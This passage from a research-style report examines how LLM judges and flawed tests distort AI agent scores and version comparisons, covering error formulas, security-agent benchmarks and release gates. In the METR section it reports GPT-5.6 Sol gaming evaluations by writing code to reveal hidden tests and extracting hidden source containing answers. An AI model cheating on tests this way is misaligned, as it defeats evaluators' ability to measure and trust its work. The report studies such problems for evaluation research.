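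Judges have also graded defensive work. *SecRespond* (2026) tests agents that investigate and repair systems after a break-in. Three judges from different companies score each checkpoint, and the benchmark uses their average. A security expert graded ten trajectories for each of 60 checkpoints without seeing the judges' scores. Agreement between the expert and the judges, measured by quadratic-weighted kappa, was 0.94, and the judges were slightly stricter.

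This version of kappa gives partial credit for near misses, so the 0.94 isn't comparable with DeepRed's 0.72. The 0.94 is also based on only one expert. Having a second expert score the same checkpoints would show how closely two people agree, which would make the 0.94 easier to interpret.

### Vulnerability reports

Some agents search code for vulnerabilities and report what they find. A judge can decide whether a report is correct. This is easier if the judge can compare the report with a record of a known vulnerability.

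In *LLM-based Code Auditing by Inferring and Evaluating Developer Assumptions* (2026), two doctoral students in security independently labelled 50 findings and agreed on all of them. The judge matched them on 48 and rejected the other two, which were correct. The researchers also checked every finding the judge accepted in the full evaluation, and only one was wrong, so false acceptances were clearly rare. The rate of false rejections is less certain because the researchers checked only a sample of the rejected findings.

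A report can also name a real vulnerability but explain it wrongly. *Beyond True or False* (2026) used GPT-5 to judge the reasoning in 4,560 reports, and two of the researchers checked 400 of its verdicts. They found that GPT-5 was wrong in 1.5% of its verdicts that the reasoning matched the reference and 9.0% of its verdicts that the reasoning didn't match.

These percentages are shares of the judge's verdicts, not false-positive or false-negative rates, so their effect on a score depends on how often the judge gives each verdict. If it accepted 1,560 reports and rejected 3,000, about 23 acceptances and 270 rejections would be wrong. The judged rate would be 34%, while the true rate would be about 40%. GPT-5 also wrote the reference explanations, which makes shared mistakes possible, but a human audit of 100 explanations found that the evidence supported all of them.

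When an agent reports a new vulnerability, there is no known answer to compare it with. The largest human check of such reports concerns Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model that produced 23,019 candidate vulnerabilities in 281 open-source projects. Help Net Security's *Most of the bugs Claude Mythos found have never been checked by a human* reports that outside security firms had reviewed 1,900 of them by May 2026 and confirmed 1,726, or 90.8%.

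The model was less reliable on severity. It rated an estimated 6,202 of the candidates as high or critical. Reviewers examined 1,752 of these, and eWeek's *Anthropic Mythos Finds 23,019 Vulnerability Candidates as Patching Lags* reports that 1,587 were real. TechRadar reports that reviewers confirmed only 62.4% as high or critical. Together, these figures imply the following:

| Result of the review | Findings | Share |
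|---|---|---|
| Real, and high or critical | about 1,093 | 62% |
| Real, but less severe | about 494 | 28% |
| Not confirmed as real | 165 | 9% |

TechRadar describes the reviewers as independent, but according to eWeek they included Anthropic. The reviewed findings may also not be typical of the other 21,119. If reviewers started with the most convincing candidates, a smaller share of the rest will turn out to be real. Anthropic's public dashboard separately lists severity ratings from Claude, the outside reviewers and the projects' maintainers.

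A vulnerability can also be real without putting anyone at much risk. Tenable's *AI code security with Claude Mythos Preview* describes more than 500 hours of testing, in which the security company's experts checked whether an attacker could reach and exploit each weakness and whether existing defences already covered it. Only a fraction of the findings were reachable, exploitable and not already covered. Tenable sells products for managing such risks, but its distinction between a real vulnerability and a serious risk is sound.

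When the same model filters findings, it can also be too strict. SecurityWeek reports that XBOW, a security company, found that Mythos was better than earlier models at rejecting false findings but sometimes also rejected true ones because the evidence didn't formally meet its criteria.

### Security patches

Evaluators can test a security patch by attacking the patched code. *PATCHEVAL* (2025) describes a procedure in which an exploit must first work on the vulnerable code and fail on the official fix. The evaluator then applies the agent's patch in a sandbox and runs the exploit again. If the exploit fails, unit tests check whether the patch has broken anything else. The exploit serves the same purpose as SWE-bench's FAIL_TO_PASS tests, and the unit tests the same purpose as its PASS_TO_PASS tests.

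Testing a patch with the exploit is more reliable than measuring how closely the patch resembles the official fix. *Evaluating LLMs for One-Shot Patching of Real and Artificial Vulnerabilities* (2025) points out that similar code may leave the vulnerability in place. The exploit is also a demanding test. *Helpful or Harmful?* (2026) cites a benchmark of 23 known vulnerabilities in Python software, of which the best of twelve models fixed five (21.7%).

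In *Why LLMs Fail* (2026), exploits caught insecure patches that functional tests missed. Of 319 patches, 24.8% passed both checks, 51.4% failed both, and 10.3% passed the functional tests but left the code vulnerable. A grader that ran only the functional tests would have accepted about 35% of the patches, and nearly three in ten of those would have been insecure. Its false-positive rate (FPR) would have been about 14%.

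A patch can pass both checks and still be bad. The exploit covers one route to the vulnerability, and another may still work. In Google's study of bugs found by sanitizers, human raters rejected most of the patches that made the failing test pass. A patch can also create a new weakness. *Helpful or Harmful?* cites a study in which Llama 3.3 introduced about nine times as many new vulnerabilities as human developers did, in forms that functional tests were unlikely to catch.

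A judge could look for these problems, and *PATCHEVAL* includes judges among its possible graders, but it warns that they see only a patch's text, not its behaviour. To measure how much that matters, researchers would need to run judges and exploits on the same patches and report the TPR and FPR, as Li did for ordinary bug fixes. Such comparisons are hard to find for security patches.

### Weaker evidence than for coding agents

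The security studies use far fewer runs and agents than the largest coding study. Their labels also come from different sources, which limits direct comparison.

| Study | Material with reference labels | Source of labels | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Li (coding) | 8,743 patches, 35 agents | Test results | Median FPR of 40% to 66% |
| Caldwell and colleagues | 3 trajectories, 1 agent | Experts, number not given | Best F1 of 0.83 |
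| Al-Kaswan and colleagues | 60 traces, 3 agents | Two of four raters per trace | Best kappa of 0.72 |
| *SecRespond* | 60 checkpoints, 10 trajectories each | One expert | Weighted kappa of 0.94 |
| *LLM-based Code Auditing by Inferring and Evaluating Developer Assumptions* | 50 findings, 5 methods | Two doctoral students | 96% agreement |
| *Beyond True or False* | 400 verdicts | Two of the researchers | 1.5% and 9.0% of verdicts wrong |

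Security judges may look more accurate here partly because their questions are easier. Most of these judges compared an agent's work with a written standard or a known answer, while Li's judges had only the issue and the patch. A reference fix also seemed to help coding judges.

The larger gap in the evidence concerns differences between agents. Li had enough submissions to measure them, but PentestJudge had only one agent, and DeepRed combined the results from three. These studies therefore can't show whether a security judge favours stronger agents, as the coding judges did.

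This is hard to fix because expert labeling takes so long. To measure a false positive rate of about 40% to within 10 percentage points, an evaluator needs roughly 92 incorrect outputs from a single agent. If two experts each spent an hour on every output, labeling would take 184 expert-hours, and the evaluator would have to repeat the work for every agent in the comparison.

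## From judge error to a wrong resolve rate

The gap between an agent's judged and true resolve rates depends on the judge's two error rates and on how many tasks the agent really solved.

### The formula for the judged rate

Let p be the true resolve rate and q the judged rate. As shares of all patches, the four possible outcomes are:

| | Correct patches | Incorrect patches |
|---|---|---|
| Judge accepts | p × TPR | (1 − p) × FPR |
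| Judge rejects | p × FNR | (1 − p) × (1 − FPR) |

The judged rate is the sum of the top row:

q = p × TPR + (1 − p) × FPR

Collecting the terms that contain p gives a shorter version, in which J is the Youden index:

q = FPR + J × p

The judge in the first section had an FPR of 0.40 and a J of 0.50, and 60% of the patches were correct. The formula gives 0.40 + 0.50 × 0.60 = 0.70, which matches the 70 patches it accepted out of 100. The formula is an arithmetic identity, so it is exact for any agent if the TPR and FPR come from that agent's own patches.

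The graph of q against p is a straight line from FPR to TPR. An agent that solves nothing scores FPR, because the judge accepts that share of its failures. A perfect agent scores only TPR, because the judge rejects some of its correct patches. If J is 0, the line is flat and every agent gets the same score.

Subtracting p from q gives the error in the score:

q − p = FPR × (1 − p) − FNR × p

The first term is the points that an agent gains from false acceptances, and the second is the points that it loses to false rejections. They cancel when

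p = FPR / (FPR + FNR)

The judge inflates an agent's score if its true resolve rate is below this crossing point and deflates it if the rate is above. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) uses the example of a judge with an FPR of 0.30 and an FNR of 0.10, whose errors cancel when the agent solves 75% of its tasks. An agent that solves 50% would score 60% with this judge, and one that solves 90% would score 84%.

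The formula also covers win rates, as Fiedler notes in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026). Here, p is how often people prefer one model's answer to another's, and q is how often the judge does. Lee and colleagues compared p and q on Chatbot Arena, a site where users vote on pairs of answers. With GPT-4.1-mini as the judge, the raw win rates were biased for all six models they tested.

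### Three coding judges

The next table applies the formula to the median rates that Li measured across 35 coding agents. GPT-6 Sol's median FPR is 0.40 and its median TPR is 0.778, so J is 0.378. The rows for 20% and 77.6% correspond to the weakest and strongest agents in the study.

| True resolve rate | Judged by GPT-6 Sol | Judged by Gemini 3.5 Flash | Judged by GPT-5 mini |
|---|---|---|---|
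| 0% | 40% | 66% | 66% |
| 20% | 48% | 71% | 70% |
| 60% | 63% | 81% | 79% |
| 77.6% | 69% | 85% | 82% |
| 100% | 78% | 90% | 87% |
| Errors cancel at | 64% | 87% | 83% |

GPT-6 Sol would score the 60% agent nearly correctly, but it would more than double the weakest agent's score and lower the strongest agent's by about 8 points. The other two judges would inflate the score of every agent in this range, because none of the agents solved enough issues to reach either judge's crossing point.

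These are illustrations rather than the agents' actual scores, because one agent's error rates may be far from the median across agents. GPT-6 Sol's FPR ranged from 2% to 69% and tended to be higher for stronger agents. Using the medians therefore probably exaggerates the errors in its judged rates for the weakest and strongest agents. If GPT-6 Sol accepted 69% of the strongest agent's failures and its TPR stayed at 0.778, the judged rate would be 76%, close to the true 77.6%, instead of the 69% calculated with the median FPR.

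In Li's follow-up study, GPT-6 Sol's median rates poorly predict the judged rate of a submission that used another scaffold, Agentless. The submission resolved 40.4% of its issues, and the median rates predict a judged rate of 55%. But the judge accepted only 10.3% of the submission's failed patches, so the judged rate could have been at most 47%, even if the judge had accepted every correct patch. With a TPR of 0.778, it would have been 38%, slightly below the true rate.

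The 0% row also applies only if the agent submits plausible patches. In Li's study, all three judges rejected every empty patch, so an agent that submitted nothing would score zero.

A judge's crossing point can also change with the type of work. On the customer-service conversations in τ-bench, GPT-6 Sol accepted only 7% of failures but rejected 79% of successes. Its errors would cancel at a success rate of about 8%, compared with 64% on patches. An agent that succeeded in 60% of conversations would score about 15% with this judge. With GPT-5 mini as the judge, which accepted 57% of failures and rejected 19% of successes, the same agent would score 71%.

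Part of this difference arises because the judges also had to enforce the company's policy, which isn't part of the benchmark's own reward. GPT-6 Sol often rejected conversations in which the agent broke a rule against calling a tool and replying to the user in the same turn. Someone who cares about that rule might prefer the judge's verdict, but the resulting score would still be a poor estimate of the benchmark's reward.

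### Why more tasks don't fix the score

Evaluators usually report a confidence interval with a score to allow for the luck of which tasks are in the benchmark. The standard 95% interval for a judged rate is roughly

q ± 1.96 × √(q(1 − q)/n)

where n is the number of tasks. As n grows, the interval shrinks around q. It doesn't move towards p, because n doesn't appear in the formula for the judge's error.

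Here are typical intervals for two agents, using GPT-6 Sol's median error rates:

| Tasks | Interval when the true rate is 20% | Interval when the true rate is 60% |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 38% to 57% | 53% to 72% |
| 500 | 43% to 52% | 58% to 67% |
| 2,500 | 46% to 50% | 61% to 65% |
| 10,000 | 47% to 49% | 62% to 64% |

For the weaker agent, every interval misses the true rate by a wide margin. For the stronger one, the intervals from 100 and 500 tasks contain the true rate, but only because they are wide. Adding tasks narrows the interval without correcting the judge's errors, so the interval from 2,500 tasks excludes the true rate.

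Statisticians separate the two kinds of error as bias, which is the same however many tasks there are, and variance, which falls as n grows. The average squared error of a judged score is the sum of the two:

(FPR × (1 − p) − FNR × p)² + q(1 − q)/n

With unlimited tasks, only the first term is left. For the 60% agent, the bias is 2.7 points, about the same as the typical error from a random sample of 330 perfectly graded tasks. For the 20% agent, the bias is 27.6 points, so on this measure the judge's verdicts on 10,000 tasks would be no better than perfect grading of two randomly chosen tasks.

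Lee and colleagues confirmed the effect by simulating the judge with an FPR of 0.30 and an FNR of 0.10 on 1,000 tasks. They repeated the simulation 10,000 times at each of 21 true rates. A 95% interval should contain the true rate in about 95% of repeats, but at all but a few of the true rates, the interval around the raw judged rate almost never did.

*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) reports the same problem in simulations of judges that were equally accurate on correct and incorrect outputs, at 60%, 70% or 80%. The intervals came close to their stated reliability only when the true rate was around 50%, where wrong passes and wrong failures cancel out.

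### High agreement with a low resolve rate

A judge can agree with the reference labels on nearly every output and still give a very misleading score when most of the outputs are failures. Suppose a judge has a TPR of 0.90 and an FPR of 0.10. Its raw agreement is 90% whatever the resolve rate, but the accuracy of its score varies a great deal:

| True resolve rate | Judged rate | Judged rate divided by true rate |
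|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 1.0 |
| 20% | 26% | 1.3 |
| 5% | 14% | 2.8 |
| 1% | 10.8% | 10.8 |

At a true resolve rate of 5%, an agent produces 19 failures for every success, so a judge with an FPR of just 10% accepts more incorrect outputs than correct ones. Out of 1,000 outputs, the judge would accept 45 of the 50 correct ones and 95 of the 950 incorrect ones, so about two-thirds of the reported successes would be false.

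This matters most for hard benchmarks, such as difficult hacking challenges, where a low score may be the main finding. If an agent truly solves 5% of tasks, a judge with an FNR of 10% would need an FPR below about 1.6% to avoid overstating the agent's score by more than one percentage point. Li's three coding judges had median FPRs of 40% or more.

### The same formula for flawed tests

A test suite is also a grader, so the same formula applies. Here, TPR is the share of correct patches that pass the tests, and FPR is the share of incorrect patches that pass. The faulty tests in the invented example from the section on reference labels had a TPR of 0.90 and an FPR of 0.10. They gave a resolve rate of 58% when 60% of the patches were correct, and a perfect agent would have scored 90%.

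Tests that reject correct patches lower the highest score an agent can reach through correct work alone. In its audit of SWE-bench Verified, OpenAI found serious faults in 82 of the 500 problems. If the tests for those problems rejected every correct patch, a perfect agent would score 83.6%. The best published score had risen from 74.9% to 80.9% in the six months before the audit, so the leading models may have had little room left to improve.

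The ceiling isn't a strict limit, because a model can sometimes pass a faulty test from memory, as GPT-5.2 did. All the frontier models OpenAI tested could reproduce an official fix or exact details of the problem description for some tasks.

These rates are difficult to measure for a real benchmark. VentureBeat reports an audit of SWE-bench Pro by Datacurve, which makes a rival benchmark called DeepSWE. Ten model configurations each attempted 30 SWE-bench Pro tasks three times, and a language-model judge decided whether the patches worked. According to the judge's verdicts, the benchmark's tests rejected correct patches 24% of the time and accepted wrong ones 8.5% of the time.

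If those figures are an FNR and an FPR, an agent that solved every task would score 76%. But the best published score on SWE-bench Pro is 80.3%, according to OpenAI. The 30 tasks may have been unusually bad, the judge may have accepted wrong patches, or the top model may have benefited from knowing the original fixes. The percentages could also be shares of all attempts rather than an FNR and an FPR. Datacurve's commercial interest is another reason to wait for an independent check.

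### When the scoring rule changes the result

A score can also depend on what the evaluator counts as a success. METR (2026) faced this problem in June when it tried to measure the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task it can complete half the time, measured by how long the task takes a person. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* describes the procedure. METR gives the model more than 100 coding tasks that take people between a few minutes and a day, measures how consistently it completes each one, and estimates the task length at which its success rate would be 50%. A model with a ten-hour horizon may take much less than ten hours to finish a task that takes a person ten hours.

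GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any other public model METR had evaluated with the same scaffold. METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using a disallowed strategy. In some intermediate submissions, the model included code to reveal the hidden tests. In another task, it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer.

METR calculated the time horizon under three rules:

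| Treatment of cheating runs | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's standard rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | over 270 hours | beyond the range that METR considers reliable |

The highest estimate is at least 24 times the lowest, even though all three are based on the same runs of the same model. METR doesn't consider any of the three figures a robust measurement of what the model can do.

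Counting a cheating run as a failure can underestimate the model's ability, because it might have solved the task honestly if it had been unable to cheat. Counting the run as a success gives the model credit for work it didn't do. Excluding these runs removed all the data for several of the long tasks that are most informative about the horizon. If the model cheated mainly on tasks it couldn't solve, excluding those runs would also make it look more capable.

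A simple resolve rate would vary much less. If an agent solved 50 of 100 tasks honestly, cheated on 20 and failed 30, its score would be 50%, 62.5% or 70% under the same three rules. A time horizon is more sensitive because it depends heavily on the results for a few long tasks. The two higher estimates are also far longer than any task in the set, so they extrapolate well beyond the data.

Errors in detecting cheating add to the uncertainty. Under the standard rule, a cheating run that METR misses counts as a false acceptance, and an honest run that it wrongly flags counts as a false rejection. Even with a perfect detector, evaluators would still have to choose which rule to use. METR also thinks the wording of prompts and task instructions can affect how often a model cheats.

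OpenAI had to approve METR's post before publication, but METR says the review didn't change its conclusions. METR believed that GPT-5.6 Sol was not significantly ahead of the best existing models on software and research tasks, based on the long-term trend in AI capabilities and other benchmark results that OpenAI shared. That makes the 270-hour figure implausible as a measure of ability, but it doesn't show that 11.3 hours is right.

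## From judge error to wrong comparisons between agents

Many evaluations only need to show which of two agents is better, for example when a team decides whether to replace an agent with a new version. A judge can get both scores wrong and still identify the better agent, as long as it makes the same errors on both.

### When the judge treats both agents alike

Suppose a judge has the same TPR and FPR on the old and the new version of an agent. Each judged rate equals FPR + J × p, so the FPR cancels out when an evaluator subtracts one rate from the other:

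judged difference = J × true difference

If a judge is better than guessing but makes some mistakes, J lies between 0 and 1, and the judged difference has the right sign but is too small. Statisticians call this attenuation. With GPT-6 Sol's median J of 0.38 on coding patches, a true gain of 10 points would look like a gain of 3.8 points. The better version still comes out ahead if there are enough tasks, but a benchmark with a few hundred tasks may not detect such a small gain, so this kind of error mainly leads to missed improvements.

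### When the error depends on the agent

If the judge's error rates differ between the two versions, the judged difference has a second part. Li calls it the differential component, d here. It is the amount by which the new version's judged rate exceeds what it would have been with the old version's error rates:

d = (change in TPR) × p + (change in FPR) × (1 − p)

Here, p is the new version's true resolve rate, and each change is the new version's rate minus the old version's. With the old version's error rates, the judged difference would have been J × true difference, as before. Adding d gives the general formula, in which J is the old version's:

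judged difference = d + J × true difference

In an invented example, the old version resolves 60% of tasks and the new one 62%. The judge's J on the old version is 0.38. Its TPR is the same for both versions, but its FPR rises from 40% to 53% with the new one. The new version fails 38% of its tasks, so d is 0.13 × 0.38, or about 5 points. The judged gain is 5 + 0.38 × 2, or about 5.8 points, nearly three times the true gain. Such a rise is plausible for an upgrade, because coding judges accepted more failed patches from stronger agents.

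The sign of the judged difference reverses when d and the true difference have opposite signs and d is larger in magnitude than J times the true difference. The table shows judged gains in percentage points for J = 0.38.

| True gain | Judged gain if d = −5 | Judged gain if d = 0 | Judged gain if d = +5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −5.0 | 0 | +5.0 |
| 2 | −4.2 | +0.8 | +5.8 |
| 10 | −1.2 | +3.8 | +8.8 |
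| 20 | +2.6 | +7.6 | +12.6 |

If d were −5 points, any true gain below about 13 points would appear as a loss in the judged scores. Adding more tasks wouldn't correct this error, just as it wouldn't correct the error in a single judged score.

A judge can produce a nonzero d even if it treats both versions' work on each task alike, because some tasks are harder to judge than others. Suppose that, out of 250 tasks, the new version solves 20 that the old one failed and fails 15 that the old one solved. The true gain is 5 tasks, or 2 points. If the judge's J is 0.3 on the 20 gained tasks and 0.5 on the 15 lost ones, it will register 6 gains and 7.5 losses on average, and so report a loss of 0.6 points.

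### Twenty pairs of agent versions

To see how large these errors are in practice, Li chose 20 pairs of successive versions from the 35 coding agents before collecting any verdicts for the main study. Twelve pairs were model upgrades, such as GPT-5 to GPT-5.1. The other eight differed in scaffold, reasoning effort or both, or were variants of a model. Three judges graded the same 250 issues for each pair, for a total of 60 comparisons.

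Across all 35 agents, the judges' rankings were fairly close to the ranking by test results, with Kendall correlations of 0.71 to 0.79. A Kendall correlation is the share of agent pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. Ignoring ties, each judge therefore ordered 86% to 90% of pairs correctly.

The judged difference between two successive versions was off by 3.8 points on average and 11.6 points in the worst case. These errors are large for such pairs, because half of the test-based differences were smaller than 5 points.

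| Judge | Average error in the judged difference | Pairs with a detectable d | Release decisions that differed from the tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 3.3 points | 12 of 20 | 4 of 20 |
| GPT-5 mini | 2.9 points | 9 of 20 | 4 of 20 |
| GPT-6 Sol | 5.1 points | 11 of 20 | 3 of 20 |

GPT-6 Sol was the best of the three at telling correct patches from incorrect ones, but it had the largest average error in these comparisons. A high J limits attenuation but does not reduce d, which matters most when two versions are close.

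The errors mostly favoured the newer version. On average, d was +6.8 points (95% interval 5.8 to 7.7), with J measured on both versions together. Attenuation offset part of this, so the judged gain was only 2.8 points too high on average. In any single pair, the study could reliably detect d only if it was about 8 points or more, so a pair with no detected d may still have had a substantial one.

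For the last column of the table, Li turned each difference into a release decision. A version counted as better or worse only if the 95% interval around the difference excluded zero, and the result was otherwise inconclusive. The tests showed an improvement in nine pairs, no clear difference in eleven, and a decline in none. With three judges per pair, the decisions were as follows:

| | Tests show an improvement | Tests are inconclusive | Total |
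|---|---|---|---|
| Judge reports an improvement | 24 | 8 | 32 |
| Judge is inconclusive | 3 | 25 | 28 |
| Total | 27 | 33 | 60 |

The judges' decisions differed from the test-based ones in 11 of the 60 comparisons. In eight of those, a judge rated the new version as an upgrade, but the test results could not establish that it was one. The new version may still have been better, and in six of the eight it scored slightly higher on the tests. But a team that relied on the judge would have been more confident in the upgrade than the evidence supported.

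One of the clearest cases is a comparison of Claude Sonnet 4.5 with the same model at a higher effort setting in a newer scaffold. On the tests, the new version solved 18 issues that the old one failed and failed 19 that the old one solved, a change of −0.4 points. With GPT-5 mini as the judge, the gain was 8.0 points (20 issues), and with GPT-6 Sol it was 9.6 points (24 issues). Both intervals excluded zero. A judge that counted all 18 improvements and missed all 19 losses would have shown a gain of only 18 issues, so both judges must also have favoured the new version on some issues where the tests showed no improvement.

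### Why an even-handed judge would disagree more often

The real judges disagreed with the tests in 11 of 60 comparisons (18%), and a judge without differential error would probably have disagreed in more. Li simulated such a judge by shuffling verdicts among the agents, as in his test for differential error. Shuffling keeps the judge's overall accuracy but removes any dependence on which agent wrote the patch. The simulated judge disagreed with the tests in about 20 of the 60 comparisons (33%).

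Attenuation explains the difference. For example, the resolve rate rose from 54.8% with Gemini 2.5 Pro to 72.0% with Gemini 3 Pro Preview, a gain of 17.2 points. With an even-handed judge whose J is 0.2, about the lowest median among the three judges on these pairs, the measured gain would be only 3.4 points. That is probably too small to detect on 250 issues, so the judge's comparison would be inconclusive and would not match the test results.

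The real judges missed only three such improvements because their differential error usually favoured the newer version, which was often the better one. The same tendency probably produced many of the eight unsupported upgrades. A low rate of disagreement can therefore result from a bias that happens to favour the better version, and that bias would not help catch a new version that was worse than the old one. None of the 20 pairs included a clear decline, so the study can't show how often these judges would approve one.

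The count of disagreements is also somewhat sensitive to which patches are included. It rose from 11 to 13 when Li removed the empty ones. The evidence for differential error is much stronger. The real judges had a detectable d in 32 of the 60 comparisons, while the simulated judge had one in about 1%.

### A judge that preferred the worse agent

None of the coding judges confidently chose a version that the tests had shown to be worse, but this did happen with customer-service agents. Li compared Claude 3.5 Sonnet with GPT-4o on 108 retail tasks from τ-bench, which each agent attempted four times. According to the benchmark's reward, Claude succeeded in 71.1% of attempts and GPT-4o in 62.0%. The 95% interval for GPT-4o's deficit was 2.5 to 16.0 points.

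Three judges also rated GPT-4o worse but overstated the gap. GPT-6 Sol rated it 17.8 points better, with an interval of 11.8 to 24.1 points. A developer who relied on GPT-6 Sol would have chosen the worse agent with great confidence.

GPT-6 Sol's J on the retail conversations was only 0.11, so attenuation alone would have shrunk the 9-point gap to about 1 point. Any d of more than 1 point in GPT-4o's favour was then enough to reverse the sign of the gap, and the actual d was almost 19 points.

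Much of that bias came from the company's rule against calling a tool and replying to the customer in the same turn. Claude broke this rule in every conversation, and did so an average of 7.4 times per successful retail conversation. GPT-4o broke it in only 43% of its successful retail conversations. The reward doesn't depend on following the rule, but the judge was instructed to assess whether the agent had followed the policy.

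GPT-6 Sol rejected 350 of Claude's successful conversations across the retail and airline tasks and cited the rule in 31.7% of those rejections, or about 111. It never cited the rule when rejecting GPT-4o's successful conversations. Based on the published success rates, GPT-6 Sol rejected about 90% of Claude's successes and 68% of GPT-4o's. If it had accepted the 111 conversations, it would have rejected about 61% of Claude's successes, so the rule could account for the whole difference between the agents. However, a judge's stated reason may not be its only reason, and some of those conversations may have had other faults.

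This example shows that a strict judge can reverse a comparison between two agents without misreading anything, if its prompt defines success differently from the reference label and the agents tend to behave differently. It covers only one pair of older agents, so it can't show how common such reversals are.

### A milder case with web agents

AgentRewardBench, the collection of web-agent trajectories with expert labels, has four agents, which form six pairs, so its 15 automatic evaluators give 90 comparisons. The evaluators' decisions differed from those based on expert labels in 29 comparisons (32%), a higher rate than for the coding judges. But no evaluator confidently chose the worse agent. In 27 of the 29, the evaluator missed a difference that the expert labels had established, and in the other two it found a difference where the labels were inconclusive.

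If confidence is ignored, the wrong agent came out ahead in only 4 of the 90 comparisons. In three of those, a judge based on GPT-4o-mini ranked GPT-4o above Claude 3.7 Sonnet, although the experts' labels put Claude 1.7 points ahead. In the fourth, a rule-based evaluator reversed a gap of 9 points, so this kind of error isn't limited to LLM judges.

The errors probably did less harm here because the agents were far apart, with success rates between 17% and 33%, and the evaluators separated successes from failures better than the coding judges did. Differential error was also limited mainly to one agent. Li found a detectable d in ten comparisons, and eight of them involved Llama 3.3, the weakest agent. The evaluators' strictness with its failures made it look even further behind.

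The evaluators were less accurate on tasks where one agent succeeded and the other failed, which matter most for comparing agents. They accepted 21.8% of the failed trajectories on these tasks, compared with 13.0% on tasks where both agents failed. Their J was about 0.55 on tasks where the agents' results differed and 0.67 on the rest. An overall J can therefore overstate how well a judge compares agents.

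In *What Does an LLM-Agent Leaderboard Rank Actually Compare?*, Huang (2026) used a larger set of trajectories from the same collection and also found that the choice of grader changed the winner. Claude 3.7 Sonnet ranked first under the experts' labels, though again by a narrow margin (33.9% to GPT-4o's 32.8%), while GPT-4o ranked first under a GPT-4o-mini judge's labels. The judge's FPR was 18%, far below the coding judges' median rates but still enough to change the order of two agents this close.

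### Promoting the agent with the higher score

Companies often use a judge to decide whether to release a new version of a customer-service agent. A language model plays the customer, a judge scores the conversations, and the company releases whichever version scores higher. *GAUGE* (Bodhwani, Tran and Wei, 2026) tested this procedure on τ²-bench, the successor to τ-bench, with 25 agent configurations from six providers. The main judge, Claude Opus 4.8, scored about 3,700 conversations on a scale of 1 to 7.

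The judge's ranking of the 25 configurations had a Spearman correlation of 0.94 with the ranking by the benchmark's reward. But Bodhwani and colleagues found that the gate's accuracy on pairs of agents depended heavily on how close the two agents were.

| Difference in reward between two agents | Pairs | Gate promotes the agent with the lower reward |
|---|---|---|
| 10 points or more | 211 | 2 (0.9%) |
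| Less than 10 points | 87 | 27 (31%) |

When two agents were less than 5 points apart, the gate chose the one with the lower reward 45% of the time, close to the 50% expected by chance. Among the 11 strongest configurations, none of the rankings from the study's four judges correlated significantly with the reward.

Overall, the gate ordered 29 of 298 pairs wrongly, and 27 of the 29 were close pairs. Most pairs in a wide field of agents are far apart, so a rank correlation across the field mostly measures whether the judge can tell strong agents from weak ones. But a team choosing between two versions of its own agent is usually comparing a close pair.

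The same applies to the coding judges. A J of 0.38 would shrink the 57.6-point gap between the strongest and weakest of the 35 agents to about 22 points, and a d of 5 points could not change their order. The same J would shrink a 2-point gap between two versions to less than 1 point, so d would determine which version appears better.

The 31% figure probably includes some errors in the reward as well as in the judge. Each agent's average reward has a standard error of about 3 to 6 points, so in some close pairs the agent with the lower reward may actually be better. The 95% interval is wide, from 12% to 50%, because many pairs involve the same few models.

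Adding judges did not help, as the average score of four judges was also higher for the agent with the lower reward in 27 of the 87 close pairs. Bodhwani and colleagues attribute this to the judges making the same mistakes. Elsewhere, they argue that different judges and rating methods often got different pairs wrong, and that noise in the reward therefore can't explain the errors. These claims are hard to reconcile, because noise in the reward would also make several judges appear wrong on the same pairs.

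When the gate ranked only pairs of agents whose judge scores differed by more than sampling noise, its error rate on the close pairs it ranked fell to 14.8%. However, it ranked only 31% to 49% of close pairs, so the team would need another method for the rest.

Companies may also check a judge against human ratings of the conversations. In *GAUGE*, three people rated 150 conversations without knowing whether the agent had completed the task. The agent had failed in 23 of the 40 conversations that satisfied them (57.5%) and in 57.3% of all 150, so their satisfaction did not predict whether the agent had succeeded. A judge could agree closely with these raters and still be useless for finding failures.

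The judge in the gate did better because it had access to the agent's tool calls and the customer's goal. Of the conversations it rated highly, 20% were failures, compared with 40% of all the conversations it scored. With a second prompt, which hid the tool calls and asked only how the conversation felt to the customer, 33% of the highly rated conversations were failures.

### When the tests can't separate two agents either

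Public leaderboards contain many pairs of agents whose scores are too close to rank, even when no LLM judge is involved. Huang compared the ten highest submissions on SWE-bench Verified, which form 45 pairs, using their test results on all 500 tasks. A submission counted as better than another only if it led by at least 2 points and the 95% interval for the difference excluded zero. Huang weighted the 12 repositories equally to see whether a lead would hold under a different mix of tasks.

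Only 5 of the 45 pairs of agents had a stable winner. In 39 pairs, there was not enough data to tell which agent ranked higher, and in the remaining pair, the result depended too heavily on the mix of tasks. These counts use intervals that treat each pair as if it were the only comparison. With wider intervals that allow for all 45 comparisons, no pair had a clear winner.

*Coding Agents Have Converged* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compared each neighboring pair among the top 30 submissions and similarly found no significant difference in any of the 29 pairs. One reason is that the leading agents solve mostly the same tasks. The top ten all solved the same 285 of the 500 tasks and all failed the same 51, so only the other 164 could distinguish them.

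A typical pair of neighbouring agents had different results on 61 tasks, but their scores were only one task apart. For the difference to be significant, one agent would have to win at least 39 of those 61 tasks, a lead of 17 tasks or 3.4 points. A judge with a J of 0.38 and the same error rates for both agents would shrink that lead to 1.3 points. If its error rates differed between the agents by a few points, the lead could easily reverse.

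Agents are hard to rank when their scores are close and there are too few tasks to tell them apart, and the benchmark's method is not the cause. On the full SWE-bench test set of 2,294 tasks, where submissions score from 0.2% to 52.6%, Liu and colleagues could separate 14 of 23 neighbouring pairs.

Even first place on SWE-bench Verified is uncertain. *SOTA or Luck?* (2026) estimated each model's rank by repeatedly drawing random sets of tasks and ranking the models on each set. The top three models came first in 30.5%, 29.0% and 26.4% of the draws. For each of the top two, the range of ranks covering at least 80% of the draws was first to sixth.

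If the tests can't establish which of two agents is better, they also can't show that a judge chose the wrong one, but they can still show that the judge was too confident, as in the eight unsupported upgrades.

### Do judges favour their own model family?

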